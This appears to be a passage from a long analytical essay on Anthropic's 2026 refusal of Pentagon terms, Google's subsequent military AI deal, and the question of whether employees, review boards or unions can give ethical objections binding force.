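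Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $3 billion, the loss would be more than 20 times what remained of the contract. This was Anthropic's own forecast, made for a lawsuit, and it assumed that all the penalties would take effect, but Lin froze most of them within a month. The government noted that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business.

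The designation that survived is narrower than Hegseth's original order. Defence contractors can use Claude for non-defence work, though some may avoid it anyway to stay on good terms with the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, describing the financial harm to one private company as "relatively contained" compared with the risk of judges managing military technology during a war.

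Legal fees are probably the least of the harm to Anthropic. Two lawsuits that last for years might cost tens of millions of dollars, which it can easily afford. Uncertainty may do more damage, because customers who want to build products on Claude have to guess how the courts will rule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned in its securities filing of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said that customers may delay or abandon purchases. Companies describe almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly because investors can sue over an omission, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expected heavy losses.

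The government can also hurt a company outside defence contracting. In June, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus of lost revenue and disruption from government actions. The export control cannot be confidently attributed to the Pentagon dispute, since the government might have had separate concerns about powerful models. But a chief executive considering a refusal cannot rule out that other agencies will also penalise the company.

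Only part of the government treated Anthropic as an enemy. Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House in April about Mythos, the company's new model, and the National Security Agency began to use it. Anthropic completed its record share sale in November, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling against it was still in force. Investors evidently did not think the dispute would ruin the company, though they might have paid more without it.

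These figures give a rough estimate of R, the expected cost of retaliation that a chief scientist's threat to resign has to overcome. Suppose a designation would cost a company $3 billion in revenue a year for three years, half of that revenue would have been profit, and the courts had an even chance of stopping the designation. R would then be about $2.3 billion. With a $0.2 billion contract and a scientist whose loss would cost $20 billion, a threat to resign would work if the chief executive thought the scientist was more than about 12% likely to carry it out. Google's R may well have been higher, since the company was exposed to antitrust cases and held other large government contracts.

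### Does refusal change anything if rivals sign?

Executives who sign disputed contracts often argue that refusing would achieve nothing, because a competitor would supply the same technology. Hegseth used a version of this argument when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

Events largely supported him. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including Google, and Michael presented them as an answer to Anthropic. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Amodei's refusal did not deny the US military a powerful model, or even remove Claude quickly, since the government planned to keep using it for up to six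 months.

But the argument leaves out the time and effort the Pentagon needs to switch suppliers. More than three months after the refusal, up to a third of its AI workflows still ran on Anthropic's models. The refusal also seems to have helped at least one rival get better terms. OpenAI won its new surveillance clauses while the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude.

A second large refusal might have achieved more. The Pentagon's choice was narrower than the number eight makes it look, because it was considering only three companies' models as replacements for Claude. If Google had refused too, the Pentagon would have had to rely on OpenAI and xAI, though it said it wanted "a diverse suite" of models and no longer wished to depend on one supplier. OpenAI could then have asked for more, and the Pentagon might have accepted binding limits to get Google back. Michael's email of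 4 March suggests the Pentagon was more flexible in private than in public.

This reply has weaknesses too. The Pentagon might have designated Google as well, or used the Defense Production Act. A broad designation would have been awkward, because the Pentagon had bought cloud services from Google since 2022 and many of its contractors presumably use Google's products. But the Pentagon could have limited the designation to Gemini. It might also have decided that two suppliers were enough.

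The companies also had a coordination problem. Each could reasonably think its own refusal was pointless if the others signed, so they could all sign even if they would have preferred to hold out together. Staff from Google and OpenAI tried to solve this with an open letter asking their leaders to stand together. But competitors who agree not to sell to a customer may break antitrust law, so the chief executives could not safely have made that agreement. They could only have refused separately and in public, as Amodei did, and hoped that others would follow.

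It is therefore mostly true that the Pentagon would get a capable model from somebody. But this substitution argument is a much weaker reason for accepting bad terms, because the terms depend on how many good alternatives the customer has. Google's decision mattered more for the terms than a minor supplier's.

### Why could Anthropic refuse?

Amodei's refusal and Pichai's decision to sign aren't explained by two commonly cited factors, founder control of Anthropic and its low defence revenue. Google's founders control Alphabet at least as firmly. Anthropic was still a private company in February, and its founders' special share is part of a structure it described to investors months later. Both companies had Pentagon contracts capped at $200 million, which was a much smaller part of Google's revenue than of Anthropic's.

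Anthropic's mission is a better explanation. The company told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In January, Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Accepting the Pentagon's terms a month later would have made him look insincere to customers and employees who had chosen Anthropic for its caution. Google had dropped its pledge against weapons a year before it signed, so Pichai had less to retract.

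Amodei also had less information than Pichai when he decided. No US company had received such a designation before, and he might have hoped Hegseth was bluffing. By April, Pichai knew the government would carry out its threat. He also knew that Lin had frozen most of the penalties on 26 March, but that the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. A cautious chief executive could have taken these rulings as a reason to wait for the courts, since the Pentagon's general deadline was more than two months away.

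Staff support probably made the refusal easier. Anthropic's employees do not seem to have campaigned against the red lines, and some might have left if Amodei had dropped them. Employees at other companies also helped. Lin cited a brief from 38 people at major AI companies when she found that the penalties would discourage public debate, and Jeff Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic too.

Anthropic's chief executive and its most vocal staff wanted the same thing from the start, whereas staff at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had to change their leaders' minds. The Anthropic case is therefore better evidence of what a company can survive if its chief executive defies the government, and poor evidence that employees can persuade him to do so.

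## Who answers for the decision, and should staff have a say in it?

A day before the deadline, Dario Amodei published his reasons for refusing the Pentagon's terms. When Google signed a deal two months later, Sundar Pichai gave no public explanation, and staff learned of it from the press. Neither chief executive owed his employees an explanation.

An accountability gap exists when a decision has consequences but nobody has to explain it or bear a penalty for it. In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which a person must justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question them, judge them and perhaps impose consequences. By this definition, Pichai is accountable to Alphabet's board, and in practice to Larry Page and Sergey Brin, but not to his staff or to anyone whom a military use of Gemini might harm.

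### Where accountability fails

Executives have no duty to answer a petition. None of the three chief executives whom Alex Turner emailed in February replied, and Pichai is not known to have answered the more than 600 people who wrote to him in April. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, they warned him that the "wrong call" could do lasting harm to Google's reputation. He could have answered that business argument without discussing ethics. The British government, by contrast, responds to any petition on Parliament's website that reaches 10,000 signatures. A written reply would not have committed Pichai to anything, but staff could have compared his reasons with what later became known about the contract. Sam Altman was not obliged to face OpenAI's staff either, but he did so at two meetings within a week of his own Pentagon deal.

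Google had no duty to tell its staff about the deal either. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that they learned of it from press coverage colleagues shared in group chats. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, came closest to telling them in a short note in that Monday's internal newsletter. He wrote that the company supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field" on lawful uses of AI, but did not mention a deal. On the day the news broke, Pichai and Jeff Dean both posted about the 20th anniversary of Google Translate.

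Classified work justifies some secrecy about a contract, but hardly about its existence, since the Pentagon named Google in a press release four days after the signing. The silence looks worse after managers' assurances that Google would not give in, which a DeepMind researcher also described to Transformer. The managers may have believed them. If so, someone above them let the assurances stand until they were false, and nobody has had to identify that person.

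It is also hard to say who is responsible for the deal because so many people contributed to it. DeepMind researchers built Gemini, Google Cloud sold it, lawyers negotiated the terms, an executive signed them, and military officers decide how to use the model. A researcher can truthfully say that she didn't choose the customer, and a salesman can truthfully say that he didn't build the product. The executive who signed can cite the lawyers' advice, and Pichai can say that Google doesn't select targets.

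Even well-informed insiders can only guess who wanted the deal. A comment beneath *Why I left Google DeepMind*, apparently Turner's own, gives the impression that Brin and Demis Hassabis favoured it, Page was disengaged, Dean mildly opposed it, and Pichai adjusted to the political climate. If this is right about Brin, an appeal to Google's founders would probably have failed too.

Once a company has put its model on a classified network, it may not know how the model is used, and so what it has to answer for. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, which draws on Claude and other AI tools to suggest targets. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He replied, "We don't know exactly how these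 models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He nevertheless said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies. The company's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and he thought the military had followed it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that these two statements are hard to reconcile, because a supplier that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether anyone followed the principle. Amodei was presumably relying on the military's general procedures. But a human can make the final decision without examining it properly. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers had split the approvals evenly around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Five officers would have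 had about seven minutes. The public does not know which figure is closer. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

Amodei knew no more about the strike at Minab than anyone who had read the news. The Pentagon could explain what happened, but in June it was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility, according to Manson and Chang.

### The problem of many hands

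In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He argued that so many government officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, which ignores what subordinates knew and did, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which tends to excuse everyone in it. Thompson held individuals responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing, where many people build each system and users can also blame the machine.

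By Thompson's test, Pichai bears the most responsibility at Google, because he could have refused. He was under pressure because the government had just punished Anthropic, but he was not forced to agree, and Anthropic was still in business. Dean helped to build Gemini, but his failure to stop the deal counts against him only so far as he could have stopped it, which is uncertain. An engineer who improved Gemini's translations in 2024 contributed a little and could hardly have foreseen the contract. One who does the same work today knows about the contract, though not what the military does with the model.

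Nearly everyone at Google could therefore plead ignorance, but that excuse is weaker when people have arranged not to know. As Turner writes, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The military has a good reason to hide its operations from suppliers, so Google's lack of knowledge is not merely convenient. But Google could have asked for an independent auditor with a security clearance, who could check how the military uses its AI without revealing those uses to the company. If Google never asked, it is partly responsible for not knowing.

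### The 2018 pledge

Some of the people involved had personally signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Its signers agree that nobody should leave the decision to take a human life to a machine, and they call for laws against weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Because such laws do not yet exist, they promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. One of their reasons is that machines would otherwise make lethal decisions "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable".

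The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. By then more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including DeepMind and Hassabis, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). Common Dreams (2018) also named Dean and DeepMind's other founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as signatories.

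Turner argues that signers who still worked at Google after the April deal had three honest options. They could explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer stood by it and why, or quit. He writes that they were trying to build the best AI in the world while Google supplied it to a military that wanted autonomous weapons, and that Google had signed away its ability to restrict how it was used. He adds that the Pentagon asked for more money for such weapons in 2026 than for the Marines.

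He also anticipates the reply that Google's contract merely fails to prohibit autonomous weapons, which is different from supporting them. The pledge's wording favours this reply more than Turner allows. It covers weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so it does not cover any kind of surveillance, or a strike that an officer approves after consulting Gemini. Gemini is also a general-purpose model, and most of its military uses are probably mundane. If supplying such a product without prohibiting its use in autonomous weapons counted as support, the Pentagon's electricity companies would be supporting those weapons too.

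But Google did more than an electricity company does. It reportedly agreed to help adjust Gemini's safety settings at the government's request. The contract also contains a non-binding sentence about autonomous weapons, so anyone at Google who read it was aware of that possible use.

Philosophers disagree about how much involvement makes someone complicit in another's wrong. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a collective wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the city would have burned even if any one aircrew had not taken part. Under his principle, it is no excuse that OpenAI or xAI would have supplied a model anyway. Most researchers are not accountable under it, because someone who improves Gemini for all its users doesn't intend to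 take part in building weapons. It is less clear whether the principle covers Google's executives. They have said that the company "proudly" works with the US armed forces, so they intend to contribute to military work, but not necessarily to this kind.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin define complicity more broadly in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In their view, people can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims, if they contribute to the wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so. Their blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much their contribution mattered and how much they knew. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity is sometimes justified. For example, an aid agency may be right to keep feeding a refugee camp run by killers, even if this helps the killers.

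Turner's charge meets this standard better, but it depends on facts that nobody outside the military knows. If the Pentagon never puts Gemini into an autonomous weapon, the signers risked breaking their promise but were not complicit in anything. If it does, those who stayed at Google will have contributed to that weapon after a clear warning. So the pledge did not clearly require anyone to resign in April. Turner's demand for an explanation is much more reasonable, because a signer who accepts the reply about general-purpose models could explain it in a paragraph.

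The same demand applies outside Google. Elon Musk signed the pledge, and his company xAI accepted "all lawful use" terms before Google did. Unlike Dean, he cannot say that someone else made the decision. Suleyman moved in 2024 to Microsoft, which, according to Fortune, has agreed to similar terms.

The many-hands problem also applies to DeepMind's signature as an organisation. DeepMind builds Gemini, but Google Cloud sells it, and Google as a whole is not known to have signed. In 2023 Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another research group, which Dean had helped to found. A lawyer could argue that the DeepMind that made the promise no longer exists in the same form, and that Google Cloud never promised anything.

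Turner wrote that Dean honoured the pledge by leaving Google in August, whatever his reasons. This roughly fits the pledge's wording, because Dean no longer builds models for Google. But he gave no public explanation that mentioned the pledge, so other signers cannot tell from his departure when the pledge requires them to leave.

Turner is equally disappointed in scientists who had no employer to defy. In September 2025 Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined more than 300 signatories in calling for international limits on AI, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic five months later, Bengio's office told Turner it would not make a statement, and Russell's association never issued one. They broke no pledge by staying silent, since signers had promised not to support such weapons rather than to oppose every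 contract. Still, people find it much easier to sign a general principle than to apply it quickly to a named customer.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis has made the most developed argument for staying. According to Turner, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on an explicit promise that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. DeepMind's founders then tried for years to get a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, so that Google alone would not control the most powerful systems they expected to build. Pichai refused, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended.

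Hassabis described his change of mind to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), in remarks that Turner quotes in Transformer. He first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good character. Later he focused on "trust that was actually useful" and on having a say in decisions. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

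Good evidence supports that doubt. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. A trusted insider can also raise a problem early, before anyone has taken a public position, and can win small changes that outsiders never hear about. If every executive with scruples resigned, people with fewer scruples would take their jobs.

Turner replies that an executive involved in the decision faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. Executives own shares, as their colleagues do, and think of themselves as part of the company. He also notes that Hassabis concluded trust was better only after losing the argument for a separate board, which may mean that he was making the best of a defeat.

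According to Turner, the essay "Trust is not Governance" by Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, independently reached the same conclusion about Hassabis's seat. Transformer reports that the day after Google signed, Kirsch called the contract's ethical wording "meaningless weasel words" and wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there. Turner had left DeepMind by the time Turner's essay came out, but Kirsch still worked there, so the criticism came from current as well as former staff.

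Kirsch's title draws a sound distinction between trust and governance. Trust is a belief about how someone will behave, while governance lets other people find out how he behaved and correct him. DeepMind's staff might be right to trust Hassabis, but they cannot find out what he said about the Pentagon deal or do anything about it if they disagree.

The deal itself is weaker evidence against his approach than Turner suggests. If taking part in such decisions improved one contract in five, any particular contract would still have an 80% chance of being no better. Turner answers that this was no ordinary contract and may have been the clearest test of their influence that Gemini's builders will ever face. He asks when they could secure a binding clause if they couldn't secure one then.

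A bigger problem with relying on trust is that it is personal and does not pass to a successor. In August, Hassabis handed DeepMind's daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Dean left. Kavukcuoglu could not inherit whatever trust the two men had built with Pichai over the years. If Google had given DeepMind's head a written right to see and question military contracts, Kavukcuoglu would have had that right from his first day.

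### The case against a staff veto

If Google's leaders had explained everything in advance and staff had still objected, there is a serious argument that the company should have gone ahead anyway. Voters elect the government that commands the armed forces and can remove it, whereas nobody elects the staff of an AI company. The 600 people who signed the letter to Pichai made up about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, and many of DeepMind's researchers live in London and cannot vote in US elections. A veto for the chief scientist would be even harder to defend, because it would give one unelected person a say over national defence that most members of Congress lack.

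Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies relations between soldiers and politicians, argues that elected civilians have "the right to be wrong". Generals usually know more about war than the president does, yet they must carry out lawful orders they consider mistaken. It would be odd if software engineers could overrule the president when generals cannot. Engineers have not seen the classified intelligence, and they will not be in danger if a tool fails or is missing. Donald Trump made this last point crudely when he accused Anthropic of endangering troops, and Amodei replied that the company was patriotic (Ma, 2026).

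A staff veto could also block contracts that its supporters may want. Employees who can block surveillance software could later block air defences for an invaded country. A workforce with different politics might refuse to serve a government that most of today's objectors would support.

Altman took a version of this position on 3 March when he told his staff, "you don't get to weigh in on that". He was referring to the Iran strike and the invasion of Venezuela, according to a transcript that Business Today credits to CNBC. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* quotes the same words, citing a source familiar with the meeting. Altman was passing on the Pentagon's view as well as his own. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, the department had made clear that it would listen to OpenAI's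 expertise on how to apply the technology, but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas.

NDTV adds that Altman suggested wanting to make such decisions may have contributed to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Little in the record supports this. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation, and in June he said that companies have to "leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers". He and Altman agree that a supplier should not approve or reject individual strikes. Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon was over whether a supplier may rule out certain uses before it signs a contract.

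Google's objectors mostly asked for the same thing as Amodei, or for Google to stay out of classified work altogether. Neither request would have given engineers a say in military operations. Altman's remark is a good answer to people who demand control over operations, but Google's staff had not demanded it.

### What the law leaves undecided

The democratic argument is strongest when elected representatives have decided what the military may do, but they mostly haven't decided on the two disputed uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that both can be lawful in some circumstances. Axios warns that without new laws, the companies' contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds.

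AI has also removed a practical protection against mass surveillance that nobody needed to write into law. Platformer argues that Americans' liberty now depends less on whether the government holds data about them, which it does, than on whether it can quickly make sense of that data. If an analyst needed a working day to assemble one person's profile from purchased records, a thousand analysts would take over 1,000 years to profile 260 million adults. If an AI system could assemble each profile for ten cents, profiling them all would cost $26 million. Legislators who wrote the older surveillance laws could assume that nobody would attempt this, so the fact that they didn't prohibit it is poor evidence that they approved of it.

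An "all lawful use" clause therefore leaves many of these decisions to officials in the executive branch, who also write the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons. Voters have some control over those officials, but much less than over a law that Congress debates in public. A defender of the Pentagon can reply that a gap in the law does not entitle a company to fill it. That is a fair objection and a good reason to treat a company's red lines as provisional. If Congress later explicitly permits a use, a company will have a much weaker case for refusing it. Until then, Congress can more easily authorise a surveillance system that does not exist than dismantle one that agencies already rely on.

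### Declining a sale

Feaver's principle also applies to people the government commands. Officers swear an oath and must follow lawful orders, whereas a company is free to turn down a customer. American law lets even conscripts claim exemption as conscientious objectors, so it would be strange if a software firm owed the military its best product on any terms. A refusal doesn't overrule the government, which can buy from someone else, build its own model or use the Defense Production Act, a power Congress granted and courts can review.

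This reply is weaker when there are few sellers. In June the Pentagon was considering only three companies' models as replacements for Claude. If all three had refused the same use, they would have come close to setting military policy, at least until the government found a way around them. It is also weaker after delivery, because a supplier that withdraws during an operation could get people killed. Both are reasons to settle the limits before signing, which is when Google's staff were trying to raise them.

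However, the right to decline a sale belongs to the company, and that doesn't mean employees should exercise it. Staff who dislike a contract can resign, and their colleagues may well support the contract. Google has not published a poll of its employees on military work, so the signatures show that hundreds objected but not what the rest thought.

Companies still have good reasons to consult staff. Researchers know where a model is unreliable, which matters when deciding whether it should help choose targets, and even the Pentagon says it wants that kind of expertise. Companies also ask staff to keep improving a product after changing what it is for. Someone who joined DeepMind while Google ruled out weapons work has a fair claim to be told that the policy has changed before deciding whether to stay. These reasons justify telling staff about a proposed deal, and hearing and answering their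 objections while the terms are still open, but they don't justify giving a veto to a few hundred signatories or to a chief scientist they trust.

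## What would give objections binding force?

An objection binds a company if the company must act on it, or at least answer it, and somebody can penalise the company for failing to. None of the 2026 petitions had this force. Employees, investors and legislators have proposed several arrangements that might give objections such force, and Google's April 2026 deal is a test case for each.

### Turner's framework

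The most detailed proposal is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which Alex Turner drafted while trying to win over Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis and has since published without the company's name. It proposes two standards for what a company's AI may do for governments, and a committee to check contracts against them.

Under the first standard, which covers the use of force, the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and engages targets unless a human has appropriate control over each engagement. An identifiable person must form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to bystanders. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate fails this standard, even if an officer formally approves every strike. Missile defence and logistics are exempt.

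The second standard, on profiling, bars the military and police from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people they have not already singled out for reasons specific to those people. Analyzing an individual requires a judge's approval if the person is in the United States, or is a US citizen or permanent resident abroad. Turner drafted the standards partly to avoid weaknesses that legal analysts had found in Anthropic's red lines. The profiling standard covers all data that enters the system, however the agency defines "collection", including data bought from brokers and data about Americans picked up incidentally.

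The chief scientist appoints the seven members of the committee, called the Review Body. At least four come from AI research and one is an outside expert, such as a specialist in the law of war. The other two come from teams that work with defence customers, because Turner wanted the cloud division to find the plan tolerable. Two or three members hold top-secret clearances and give the others unclassified summaries of what they have seen.

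### The April deal, step by step

Suppose that Google had adopted the framework in 2025, and that its negotiators brought the Pentagon's terms to the Review Body in March 2026.

1. A reviewer from AI research decides whether the contract plausibly engages either standard. Contracts for translation or maintenance would go ahead at once and get a check afterwards. A contract for "any lawful government purpose" on networks that handle mission planning and targeting engages both standards, so Google has to wait for the review before it signs.
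2. Google hands over the documents. Because the Pentagon wants "all lawful use" terms, these include the government's own legal memoranda on why the intended uses are lawful.
3. The reviewers have ten working days from the moment they confirm that the papers are complete, and can take up to ten more by issuing a written hold. For the full 20 days to end on 27 April, when Google signed, the papers would have had to be complete by 30 March.
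4. Reviewers whose own team negotiated the deal step aside. If both defence members work for Google Public Sector, five reviewers remain, one more than the minimum.
5. The five almost certainly find the contract non-compliant. The framework allows models on air-gapped networks only for tasks such as translation, and only after researchers have stripped out the capabilities needed for targeting and profiling. Google supplied general-purpose Gemini.
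6. The reviewers tell Dean within two working days. He has two more to approve the deal himself or refer it to Sundar Pichai.
7. Pichai can renegotiate, or he can sign anyway and explain his reasons to the reviewers in writing.
8. If most of the reviewers still disagree, the next yearly report to the company's AI staff counts one more overridden finding and records who overrode it. The report leaves out the finding itself and Pichai's reasons.

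Pichai could therefore have signed the same contract. He would have had to explain why in writing, and he might have preferred to ask for terms that were easier to defend, such as the control over safety mechanisms that OpenAI says it kept. But one more overridden finding in an internal report would do little to deter a chief executive who fears that the Pentagon will treat his company as it treated Anthropic.

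Two less prominent provisions might have mattered more. One lets an employee assigned to a deployment ask whether it complies, and requires an answer within ten working days. The other prevents the company from making that employee keep working on the deployment if leaders have overridden a finding. Google's deal reportedly obliges it to help adjust Gemini's safety settings, so the right to stop working on a deployment would cover the employees who make those adjustments.

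The other provision starts the reviewers' deadline only when their file is complete. Turner describes the delay as capped at ten days, but the reviewers decide which documents a complete file needs. If they required the Pentagon's legal memoranda and the Pentagon refused to release them, the ten days would never begin. Turner presumably didn't intend to let an advisory committee stall a contract indefinitely, and Google's lawyers would probably have removed that power before adopting the plan.

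The escalation rule has the opposite defect. Reviewers can take a dispute to the company's board if five of the seven maintain a finding about force, or if six maintain a finding about profiling. If two members stand aside, the remaining five would have to be unanimous to escalate a finding about force, and could never escalate one about profiling. Turner may not have minded much, because he included escalation partly as something to give away in negotiations.

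### Why it depends on the chief scientist

The chief scientist chooses the reviewers and their chair, and can remove a reviewer by giving a written explanation. He can also approve a non-compliant contract without referring it to the chief executive. Turner added many protections against quietly undermining the committee. For example, managers may not hold reviewers' findings against them when deciding promotions, and anyone who wants to dissolve the committee must give AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose its unresolved findings. These protections don't help if the chief scientist appoints seven reviewers who agree with the sales team.

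The plan also needed someone powerful to get Google to adopt it, and Dean did not take it up. If he had set up the committee, his departure in August would have tested it almost immediately. The framework passes a departing chief scientist's powers to the committee's chair. Hassabis, the new chief scientist, would therefore not have received them, though he could reasonably have argued that they came with the job.

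Turner argued to management that the framework would protect the company in court. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor whose staff had worked at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, although CACI argued that it had acted under government direction. Turner reasons that a company with a documented review process could better defend itself against a negligence claim. This is sensible as long as the executives follow the review's advice, but if they don't, the same records would show that their own experts warned them.

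Turner proposes having a company lawyer attend every meeting, so that attorney-client privilege keeps the file secret. But US courts don't treat a discussion as privileged merely because a lawyer was in the room, and a committee that mainly gives ethical and technical advice might not qualify. Secrecy would also disadvantage the objectors, who would learn that leaders had overridden a finding but not what the finding was.

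### Could an ethics board have a real veto?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the problem into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. Turner's framework gives the Review Body generous resources, with at least four full-time staff and members who can spend a fifth of their working hours on it. The framework is weak on legal structure and decision-making, because the Review Body is inside the company and the executives can overrule it.

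Even an advisory board can sometimes stop a project if its members are willing to leave publicly. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted against a trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. After a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced a plan for Taser drones in schools anyway. Nine of the board's members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Turner's framework includes a weaker version of this threat. A reviewer who resigns over the handling of a finding may tell all AI staff, in general terms, what the disagreement was about without anyone's approval.

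A company can go further and promise to follow a board's rulings. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a separate trust and has promised to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. An AI company could make a similar promise about contracts. If Google had done so and given the board Turner's two standards to apply, it could not have signed the April deal without publicly breaking that promise.

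Of all the proposals, an outside board whose decisions bind the company would most clearly have changed the outcome, which is also why a company is unlikely to adopt one. A company that bound itself this way might be designated a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was, and the board would be unelected, just as the staff are. Google's experience isn't encouraging either. In 2019 it announced an external council to advise it on AI ethics, then cancelled it nine days later after thousands of employees objected to one member.

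### The union at DeepMind

A union depends less on an executive's goodwill, because British law can force an employer to negotiate with it. According to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), its members at DeepMind voted by 98% in May to seek recognition. Nolan points out that only union members took part. The result is therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind's other employees want.

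The members want an end to military use of Google's AI, an independent ethics body, a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of the old pledge on weapons and surveillance. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might win staff a place in ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board.

On 19 May Google rejected voluntary union recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. The talks failed, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report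 by Wired, quotes a union officer's complaint that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

The committee had not announced a decision by the start of December, but staff expected to vote soon. Estimates of how many people the union would represent range from about 1,000 to 1,200. Recent changes in the law help the unions. Since April 2026, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast. Previously, at least 40% of all the workers concerned also had to vote in favour. If 300 of 1,000 workers voted, 151 votes in favour would now be enough, whereas the unions would previously have needed 400. The same Act gives unions a right of access to workplaces,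 and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices.

Even if staff won the vote, Google would not have to negotiate over its work with the Pentagon. For unions that win recognition this way, the *Employment Relations Act 1999* defines collective bargaining as negotiation over "pay, hours and holidays", unless both sides agree to add other subjects. The current *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* keeps the same three subjects. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, based on interviews with two of the organisers, that DeepMind's management makes this argument to staff. Management is right about the statutory minimum. Even on pay, the law requires an employer to negotiate but not to agree.

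The union would have to win the rest by pressure, most obviously by striking. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need continuous maintenance. But British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or how an employer allocates work.

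The wording of a demand can affect whether it gives rise to a trade dispute. In 1977, broadcasting staff threatened to block the BBC's transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the staff had asked for a term in their contracts that they need not work on such broadcasts. On that reasoning, DeepMind's staff would have a stronger legal position if they went on strike for a right to refuse military work than for the cancellation of Google's contract.

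A right to refuse would have made little difference in April. Gemini already existed, Google Cloud was selling it, and researchers who declined to help could not have withdrawn work they had already done. The right might matter later, when Google has to adapt the model or its safety settings for the military, but Google could give that work to staff in California, whom the British union would not represent. Refusals would affect contracts only if most of the people with the necessary skills joined in.

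### Shareholders

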